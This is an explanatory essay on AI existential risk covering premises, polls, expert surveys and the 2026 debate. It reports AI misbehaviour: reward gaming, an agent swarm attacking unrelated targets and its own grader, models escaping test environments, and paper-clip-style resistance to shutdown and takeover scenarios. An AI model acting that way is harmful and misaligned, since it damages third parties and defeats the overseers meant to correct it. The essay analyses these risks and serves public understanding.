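# Why some people are unconcerned about advanced AI, and when AI risk should be taken seriously

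## What is in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or permanently and severely reduce humanity's control over its future. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, traces the idea back to 1965, when the computer scientist I.J. Good reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

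Many people, including experts, are unconcerned about existential risk from AI. Here, "unconcerned" means thinking that this risk needs no serious attention, either at all or for now. They may still think that AI does a good deal of harm. The disagreement is about advanced AI, which matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, and especially about superintelligence, which would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

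As of late 2026, no AI system is a superintelligence. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at Anthropic and other leading AI companies. He says they have improved about as much in biology, physics and mathematics. Models also work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks autonomously, alone or in large groups, and they do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

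### The argument for concern

Worried people differ over details, but most versions of their argument rest on five premises.

1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. They may build it soon.
3. Its goals may differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. A system with wrong goals and enough ability could take control from people, or kill them.
5. People may be unable to undo the result.

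A pocket calculator already beats everyone alive at long division. The first premise extends that superiority to nearly all intellectual work at once, including designing AI. AI design matters most because it gives AI a way to keep improving. Once a system is as good at AI research as its developers, they can set it to improve itself; the improved version does the same job better, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the period from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff". Some critics reject the premise outright. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brookings cites, holds that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that nothing in a language model could support experience. She may be right about experience, but a machine that planned and persuaded better than any human would pose the same problem whether or not it felt anything.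 The computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun object more narrowly that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, which leaves open that a machine trained in some other way might.

Advanced AI could arrive soon even though little of it was visible a few years ago, because exponential growth is hard to notice until late. If someone poured a few ounces of water into the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubled the amount every 18 months, there would be almost nothing to see after 60 years, but the water would be 40 feet deep after 80 years and the lake would be full five years later. A July 2025 Brookings commentary gives this example but disputes the argument, since exponential growth in a finite system must stop somewhere. The commentary also found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician.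 That judgement has not held up well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that since about the summer of 2026 AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. A survey that Brookings cites has held up better. Of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. However, the survey question covered only whether scaling would be enough, not how soon someone would find whatever else was missing.

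The premise about wrong goals is the easiest to illustrate, because AI systems have learned wrong goals many times on a small scale. A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards, and it implies no wishes or feelings. Developers once trained an agent to play a computer racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a high score would go with winning. The agent learned to collect more points by going round in circles, and never finished the race. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so any gap between the reward and the developers' real aim becomes part of what the system learns. The problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend is called alignment. The racing agent did exactly what its developers had rewarded, so there is little comfort in the common reply that AI is a tool and does only what people tell it to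 do.

A more serious case was the 2026 event that Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic.

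The standard example of how a wrong goal could lead to a struggle with people is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maker. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of producing paper clips. More metal and energy mean more paper clips, so the system takes resources from other uses. People try to switch it off. It can't make paper clips when it is off, so resisting people serves the goal, and a system much more capable than they are would probably succeed. The system doesn't need to hate people or love life to resist, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio regards survival as the most dangerous subgoal that a capable system might form in this way. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a cleverer system would win, which is also the step that critics such as Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus challenge most.

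People have made most technologies safer by having accidents and correcting the causes. Extinction would rule that out, and so could loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the incident could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Cleaning one machine would leave the others running and able to infect it again. People might still recover from such a disaster, at great expense. The argument that the harm would be permanent therefore depends on a system that can keep defeating every attempt at repair.

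The premises form a chain, so the whole is less likely than any single link. Take each as a claim about what will happen within some fixed period, and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If every link is at 90%, the product is about 59%. If every link is at 60%, it is about 8%, and if four are at 90% and one is at 5%, it is about 3%. Strong doubt about a single link therefore lowers the product a lot. Yet 3% is a large number when the outcome is extinction, and a longer period raises both p₂ and the product. Other routes, such as people using AI to make biological weapons, would add to the total.

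### September 2026

For decades this was mostly an argument among specialists. It became a major public debate in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of making a language model. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.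 Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure of the race, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not call the safety work fake. The posts passed 150 million views within days.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. His personal judgement was that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade, and he said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might cause extinction.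 Others in the field backed him. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, believed more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Amodei's essay was published by Saturday 12 September. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had; he does not mean a halt. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Amodei also called for common limits among AI companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model.

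The backlash came from people who agreed on little else. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Yang Chen (2026), reporting in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, writes that Michael also attributed the alarm to fear of change and thought that markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could limit the harm. Neither Michael nor Anthropic was a neutral judge, since his department was fighting the company in court and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia argued against any slowdown on the same day and at the same conference at which Amodei repeated his call for one. From the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*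 (2026) described the warnings as a bid for investment that distracts from damage AI is already doing.

Some of the critics were themselves concerned about advanced AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon did not tell people what to do about the risk. This is a little unfair, because the thread mentions pacing agreements between American companies and, if those fall short, a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

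### Three questions that people run together

People in the September dispute were often answering different questions, because "should we worry about AI?" can mean three things: how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and when it makes sense to spend effort on preventing it.

Hubinger's estimate addresses both likelihood and timing because it gives a probability by a certain date. Someone who put the chance at 1% within ten years and 30% within fifty would disagree with Hubinger about the coming decade but still be very worried about the century. Similarly, a critic who calls extinction by 2030 absurd has not ruled it out by 2060. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a dice roll with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author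 says which precautions it assumes.

When to spend effort also depends on how long the protective work takes and whether anyone can usefully do it yet. Suppose the work takes five years and the best guess is that superintelligence is twenty years away, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it arrives in year eight. Anyone who waits more than three years accepts a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late, even though the best guess leaves fifteen years to spare. But early work may be wasted. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He favours slowing down in 2026 because current models do show the faults that researchers need to study.

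A Brookings commentary grants that building superintelligence before solving alignment would be extremely risky, but still advises policymakers to give most of their time to more urgent harms. It recalls a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk might be like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Part of the case for waiting to address existential risk was that AI systems were nowhere near doing AI research, but that is no longer true. The other part is that money and attention are scarce and present harms are certain, which does not depend on any forecast.

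### Ways of being unconcerned

A person can thus be unconcerned because they deny any one of the five premises, or because they deny none but answer "not yet" to the question about effort. The table lists each kind of unconcern, the point it depends on, and what someone who holds it can still accept.

| Kind of unconcern | Premise or question it turns on | What its holder can still grant |
|---|---|---|
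| Machines cannot surpass people across the board | Premise 1: far more capable AI is possible | AI is a powerful and sometimes harmful tool |
| Superintelligence is decades away, or AI will spread slowly | Premise 2, and how soon | The danger may be real in the long run |
| AI does only what people tell it to do | Premise 3: wrong goals | People can misuse AI |
| Intelligence brings neither a drive for power nor enough power to win | Premise 4: taking control or killing | Systems will often have faulty goals |
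| Markets, companies and governments will correct failures | Premise 5: no way to undo the result | Serious accidents will happen |
| Talk of extinction sells products and hides present harms | How likely (whether to trust insiders), and when to spend effort | AI companies need strict regulation |
| Delay would cost more than the risk | When to spend effort | All five premises, if the probability is low |
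| It is too early for useful work | When to spend effort | All five premises |
| Machines will visibly take over ordinary work first | How soon, and when to spend effort | All five premises, on a slower timetable |
| A clear warning will come in time | When to spend effort | All five premises, if the early failures are small |

The charge of salesmanship concerns the people who give the warnings and does not refute any of the five premises. If companies profit from frightening people, their statements are weaker evidence, but whether a machine can outwit its makers does not depend on who gains by saying so. The charge also applies less well to some people than to others. Constantin reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

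Few people hold only one of these views. The Brookings commentary, for example, argued that superintelligence was remote, that nobody could yet say which methods would lead to it, and that other harms were more pressing. Rapid progress in 2026 is strong evidence against the first claim, weaker evidence against the second, and almost none against the third.

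## How many people are unconcerned, and who they are

In American polls from the autumn of 2026, between a quarter and a little over a third of adults did not express much worry that AI might end humanity. The figure varies mostly because pollsters worded the question differently. Unconcerned AI researchers are harder to count because most of those contacted for surveys never reply, and someone who gives the typical answer, a chance of about 5%, could be either concerned or unconcerned.

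### The American public

Several polls came soon after the September dispute. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports the results. Quinnipiac University published its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. On 8 October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

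| Poll | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Politico and Public First | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac University | What should American AI companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | Stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
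| Politico and Public First | Should AI development pause, or continue for the sake of its benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned AI could threaten human survival. When Public First asked how large the risk was, the worried total was ten points lower, at 63%. The strongest answers were about equally common in both polls, with 38% very concerned in Quinnipiac's and 37% calling the risk significant or almost certain in Public First's. So a little over a third of American adults seem to be seriously worried. Roughly another third are uneasy but not alarmed, and the rest are unconcerned or have no opinion.

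Wording affects answers more when pollsters ask what to do about AI. When the only choices were to pause or to continue as before, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as a choice, and only 30% wanted companies to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

It is also unclear which danger people have in mind. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The five-premise argument for concern is about systems that act against their makers' intentions, but many of the 73% may be worried about something else, such as what an army or a terrorist group could do with AI.

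Most people who are unconcerned about human survival are not relaxed about AI in general. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. At most 9% did not, so at least 16 of the 25 percentage points who were unconcerned about survival must be people who want guardrails. More than half (53%) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had barely changed since March, so the alarm in September does not explain it.

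### Party

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. After three years of rapid progress in AI, the conservative figure has barely changed, at 44%, while the liberal figure has risen to 61%.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. The gap was much narrower when Public First asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity, which 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's considered at least moderate. Support for a pause was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among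 Trump voters.

Conservatives' views may have held steady while liberals' changed because people take cues from politicians they trust. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. The polls cannot confirm this explanation, and a general dislike of regulation would produce much the same pattern. Voters have not split into two camps over AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although only 26% in Public First's poll thought those leaders' warnings were marketing.

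### Do worried people give the issue priority?

The autumn polls covered only AI, so they don't show how respondents would rank it against inflation or health care. A person can be very concerned about extinction and still vote based on grocery prices. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, whether they agreed with that May's one-sentence statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. These results don't show how respondents rank AI either, because they could agree without giving up any other priority.

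In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities said so of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, as did about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. A Minnesota truck driver told reporters that his greatest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

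Some survey questions do include a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. That is strong support, but most respondents would lose little from slower AI development, since companies and their investors would bear the losses first.

Expectations about timing may also explain why worry leads to so little action. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, where the research took place. It found that 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Somebody who fears for humanity but expects to be doing much the same job in 2030 has little reason to act this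 year. It is still unknown how many worried people would change their vote over AI.

### AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's best-known survey, which drew 2,778 respondents in 2023. Participants received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was future AI advances, with no time limit. The second added a 100-year limit. In the third, the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two questions and 10% for the third. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

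The medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so the question about control should not have had the higher median. Each respondent answered only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if a change of wording can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% is not worth arguing over.

Two questions about timing show the same weakness on a larger scale. In the journal version of the study, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be fully automated by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, and most of the 69-year gap must come from how people think about the word "occupation". The 2047 date was 13 years earlier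 than the one from the 2022 round.

Answers also varied widely. On the question with no time limit, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Overall, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from machines of this kind were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Researchers can expect AI to go well and still think the danger deserves work, so their optimism doesn't mean they are unconcerned.

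Experts and the public differ most in their optimism about AI's benefits. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally. An expert who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may therefore be weighing it against large gains, while a member of the public who gives the same estimate may expect little benefit.

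Critics of the AI Impacts survey have focused on who answered it and what they were asked. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried had never opened it. If everyone who did not reply would have put the risk below 10%, the share at 10% or above would fall from between 38% and 51% to between 6% and 8%. That is an extreme assumption, and nobody has shown that non-respondents' views are close to that uniform. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts describes its efforts to reduce non-response bias and notes that a larger survey of researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

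Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. His objection is reasonable for the three extinction questions but weaker for the figure for optimists, which comes from a question about the full range of outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Selection may also bias the results in more than one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about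 the field's potential. These researchers may expect powerful AI sooner, but it is unclear whether they would fear it more or less.

Despite these faults, the surveys suggest that concern among researchers has grown, though their samples and questions differ too much to plot a trend line. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the median machine learning researcher surveyed in 2019 gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2024 and posted its report in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most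 capable systems.

People can be concerned about AI without being concerned about losing control of it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice had only about twice the support expected by chance. The five-year horizon also favours dangers that already exist over ones that depend on more capable systems.

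### Two pictures of AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why some experts worry about AI and others do not. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers. Most of those ten came from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

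Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, drawn mainly from objections that other AI researchers had made in interviews. The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own (37% agreed) also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (43%) and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly (35%). Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, tended to think both that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

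These are clusters of beliefs, and many people hold some from each. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of the sample thought both. The two views are compatible, because someone may believe that the public debate exaggerates the danger and still want specialists to study it.

The beliefs about goals and the off switch, which treat AI as a tool, contradict the premises that AI could have the wrong goals and that it could take control. In the survey, 42% also agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. Both figures have probably changed since, because the answers depend directly on how fast AI is improving.

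Field's most quoted finding is that the experts who knew least about AI safety worried least. Many did not know its basic terms. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paper-clip example, or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

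The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The square of that, about 5%, is the share of variation the two have in common. The groups are also small. Around 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them trusted the off switch. If all ten or so safety researchers were in this group and none of them trusted it, then about a quarter of the other fifteen did. Much of the gap would then come from the safety researchers, who need to know the term for their job and may have chosen that job because they were worried.

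The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering than the others. A sceptic could therefore make the opposite argument, with about as much support, that worried people don't know enough about how these systems work.

### Does exposure persuade?

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI risk changes people's opinions. Participants read one of four short, randomly assigned texts and rated the nine statements again. Three texts were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The reading took less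 than five minutes. Only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

A live talk and discussion did change some minds. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 more, and then took questions. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median overstates the change because respondents chose between seven broad ranges. Estimates stayed the same for 54 people, rose for 29 and fell for 6.

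Kestin and Soares found that newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts may have already known the arguments, or may have found Kestin's objections stronger than newcomers did, but two people are too few to tell. The results also call for caution because there was no comparison group, some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped write up the results.

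The most useful result is that, before Soares began, the audience's familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with their estimates. Those who had read little were about as worried as those who had read a lot, and both groups were far more worried than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate was 5% on nearly the same question. (The Harvard version added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.) People who go to such a talk are evidently worried already, whether or not they know the arguments. So people can become worried before they read about the subject, while Field's conclusion requires the reading to come first.

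The national polls give a further reason to doubt that people are unconcerned because they are uninformed. Very few Americans are likely to have heard of instrumental convergence, yet 73% are concerned about human survival. If unfamiliarity with safety research were enough to make people unconcerned, the public would be the least concerned group. Hearing the arguments probably does persuade some newcomers who are willing to listen, at least briefly, but differences in exposure are a much weaker explanation for why people who have spent years on AI reach opposite conclusions.

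### Professional culture

Professional habits may be part of the explanation. Field draws on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophical one. Engineers start from existing systems and work on faults that are already serious, or small ones they expect to grow. People who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments to consider how such systems would behave. Nearly all the early writing on existential risk was philosophical, and a researcher trained to trust experiments could dismiss it without feeling careless. When Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, they preferred material on AI risk that was technical and written by people from their own field.

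AI researchers also had a historical reason to avoid the subject of AI risk. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after researchers promised more than they could deliver. For a long time after that, scientists who talked about human-level machines risked looking unserious, and worrying about machines beyond human level must have looked worse. This helps explain why the field ignored the subject for so long, but it isn't evidence that the field was wrong to do so.

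Views also differ between universities and the companies that build the most capable models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from both, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Sacher and colleagues found an even larger gap between company staff and the public. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

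Company researchers may be better informed than outsiders. They work with models that outsiders have not seen, and 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies and governments to keep more of the most advanced systems for internal use. But companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and employees who own shares gain if others believe in it too. Opinions also vary among people who work at companies. In Field's small sample, industry professionals were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, scoring 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Most people in the AI industry do not work at Anthropic or OpenAI, and an engineer who spends the day fixing an unreliable product may find it hard to imagine the technology taking over the world.

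## The view that intelligence has limits and machines will not seek power

In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about whether superintelligent AI would endanger humanity. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on 20 September. Pinker declined, saying that staged debates reward put-downs and turn a complex issue into a yes-or-no question, and instead defended his views in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

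Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers, but he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI built to make paper clips uses human bodies as raw material. He doubts that intelligence can grow without limit and that a very intelligent machine would try to take control. The two doubts don't depend on each other. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun both expect machines to surpass people eventually, but still think the fear of extermination is unfounded.

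### Is intelligence a quantity?

In his letter, Pinker objects that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In November he contrasted a mechanism with an elixir, and the distinction wins him a point in Hollis Robbins's satirical verdict on the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026).

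A chess engine shows what he means. It beats every human at chess and improves with a faster computer, but no amount of computing power would let it plan a delivery route, because nothing in it represents roads. If human thinking consists of many mechanisms like this, each suited to its own kind of problem, then there is no single scale on which a machine approaches and then passes human level. Developers would have to build or train each ability separately, and the ones a machine would need to overpower people might come late or never.

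The essayist Mike Brock supports part of this view with an argument about measurement. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), he draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that amounts of a true quantity add up, as two one-metre planks laid end to end make two metres. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like that. An IQ score only places a person relative to the average of a reference group, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice as much of anything as someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another and whose equal steps do not represent equal differences in hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

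Brock's main target is Sam Altman's statement that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

If this were literally true, every tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence, but "the same amount" has no meaning until someone finds a unit for measuring intelligence. Brock makes the same criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary school pupil and a clever high school student, and then extrapolated the trend.

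This is a good objection to forecasts that treat intelligence as a number on a graph. It weakens the argument for concern much less, because that argument needs only comparisons. A machine that did better than the best human on every intellectual task that matters for running a company, a laboratory or an army would be superintelligent by the usual definition, without anyone having to add up the scores or say how much more intelligent it is. Similarly, diamond scratches every other mineral on the Mohs scale whether or not the steps are equal. Researchers who want to measure growth can use quantities that have units, such as the number of hours a skilled person would need for the longest task that a model can complete.

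Alexander gives Pinker a similar answer. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He claims his argument needs nothing more philosophical.

Alexander also argues that intelligence is more unified than Pinker allows. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*, and Pinker himself has defended the idea for humans. Alexander points to studies that found similar patterns in rats and primates, and to work that found something similar in birds. He adds that the AI models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, even though their developers often didn't try to train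 the extra skills.

The comparison between AI generations is weaker evidence than it looks. Later models have more data, more computing power and more training of nearly every kind, so their skills would rise together even if the skills were independent. Similarly, a car built in 2020 has a better engine, brakes and radio than one built in 1960 because manufacturers improved all three, not because a general factor of car quality links them. A fairer test would compare models of the same generation, or measure how training one ability affects the others. The argument from *g* has a similar gap, because *g* describes differences among members of a population and does not provide a scale running from ants to data centres. The writer Richard Hanania, who has discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggests that arguments over *g* have primed people to believe in such a scale.

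Still, Alexander's remark about untrained skills is important because Pinker's view has trouble explaining it. Unlike chess engines, language models picked up translation, programming and a good deal of arithmetic from the same basic training, which was to predict text. Developers did not need to build a separate mechanism for each ability. Pinker can still say that the abilities may be uneven, and if planning or persuasion lagged far behind programming, people would have more time.

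### The limits of thinking

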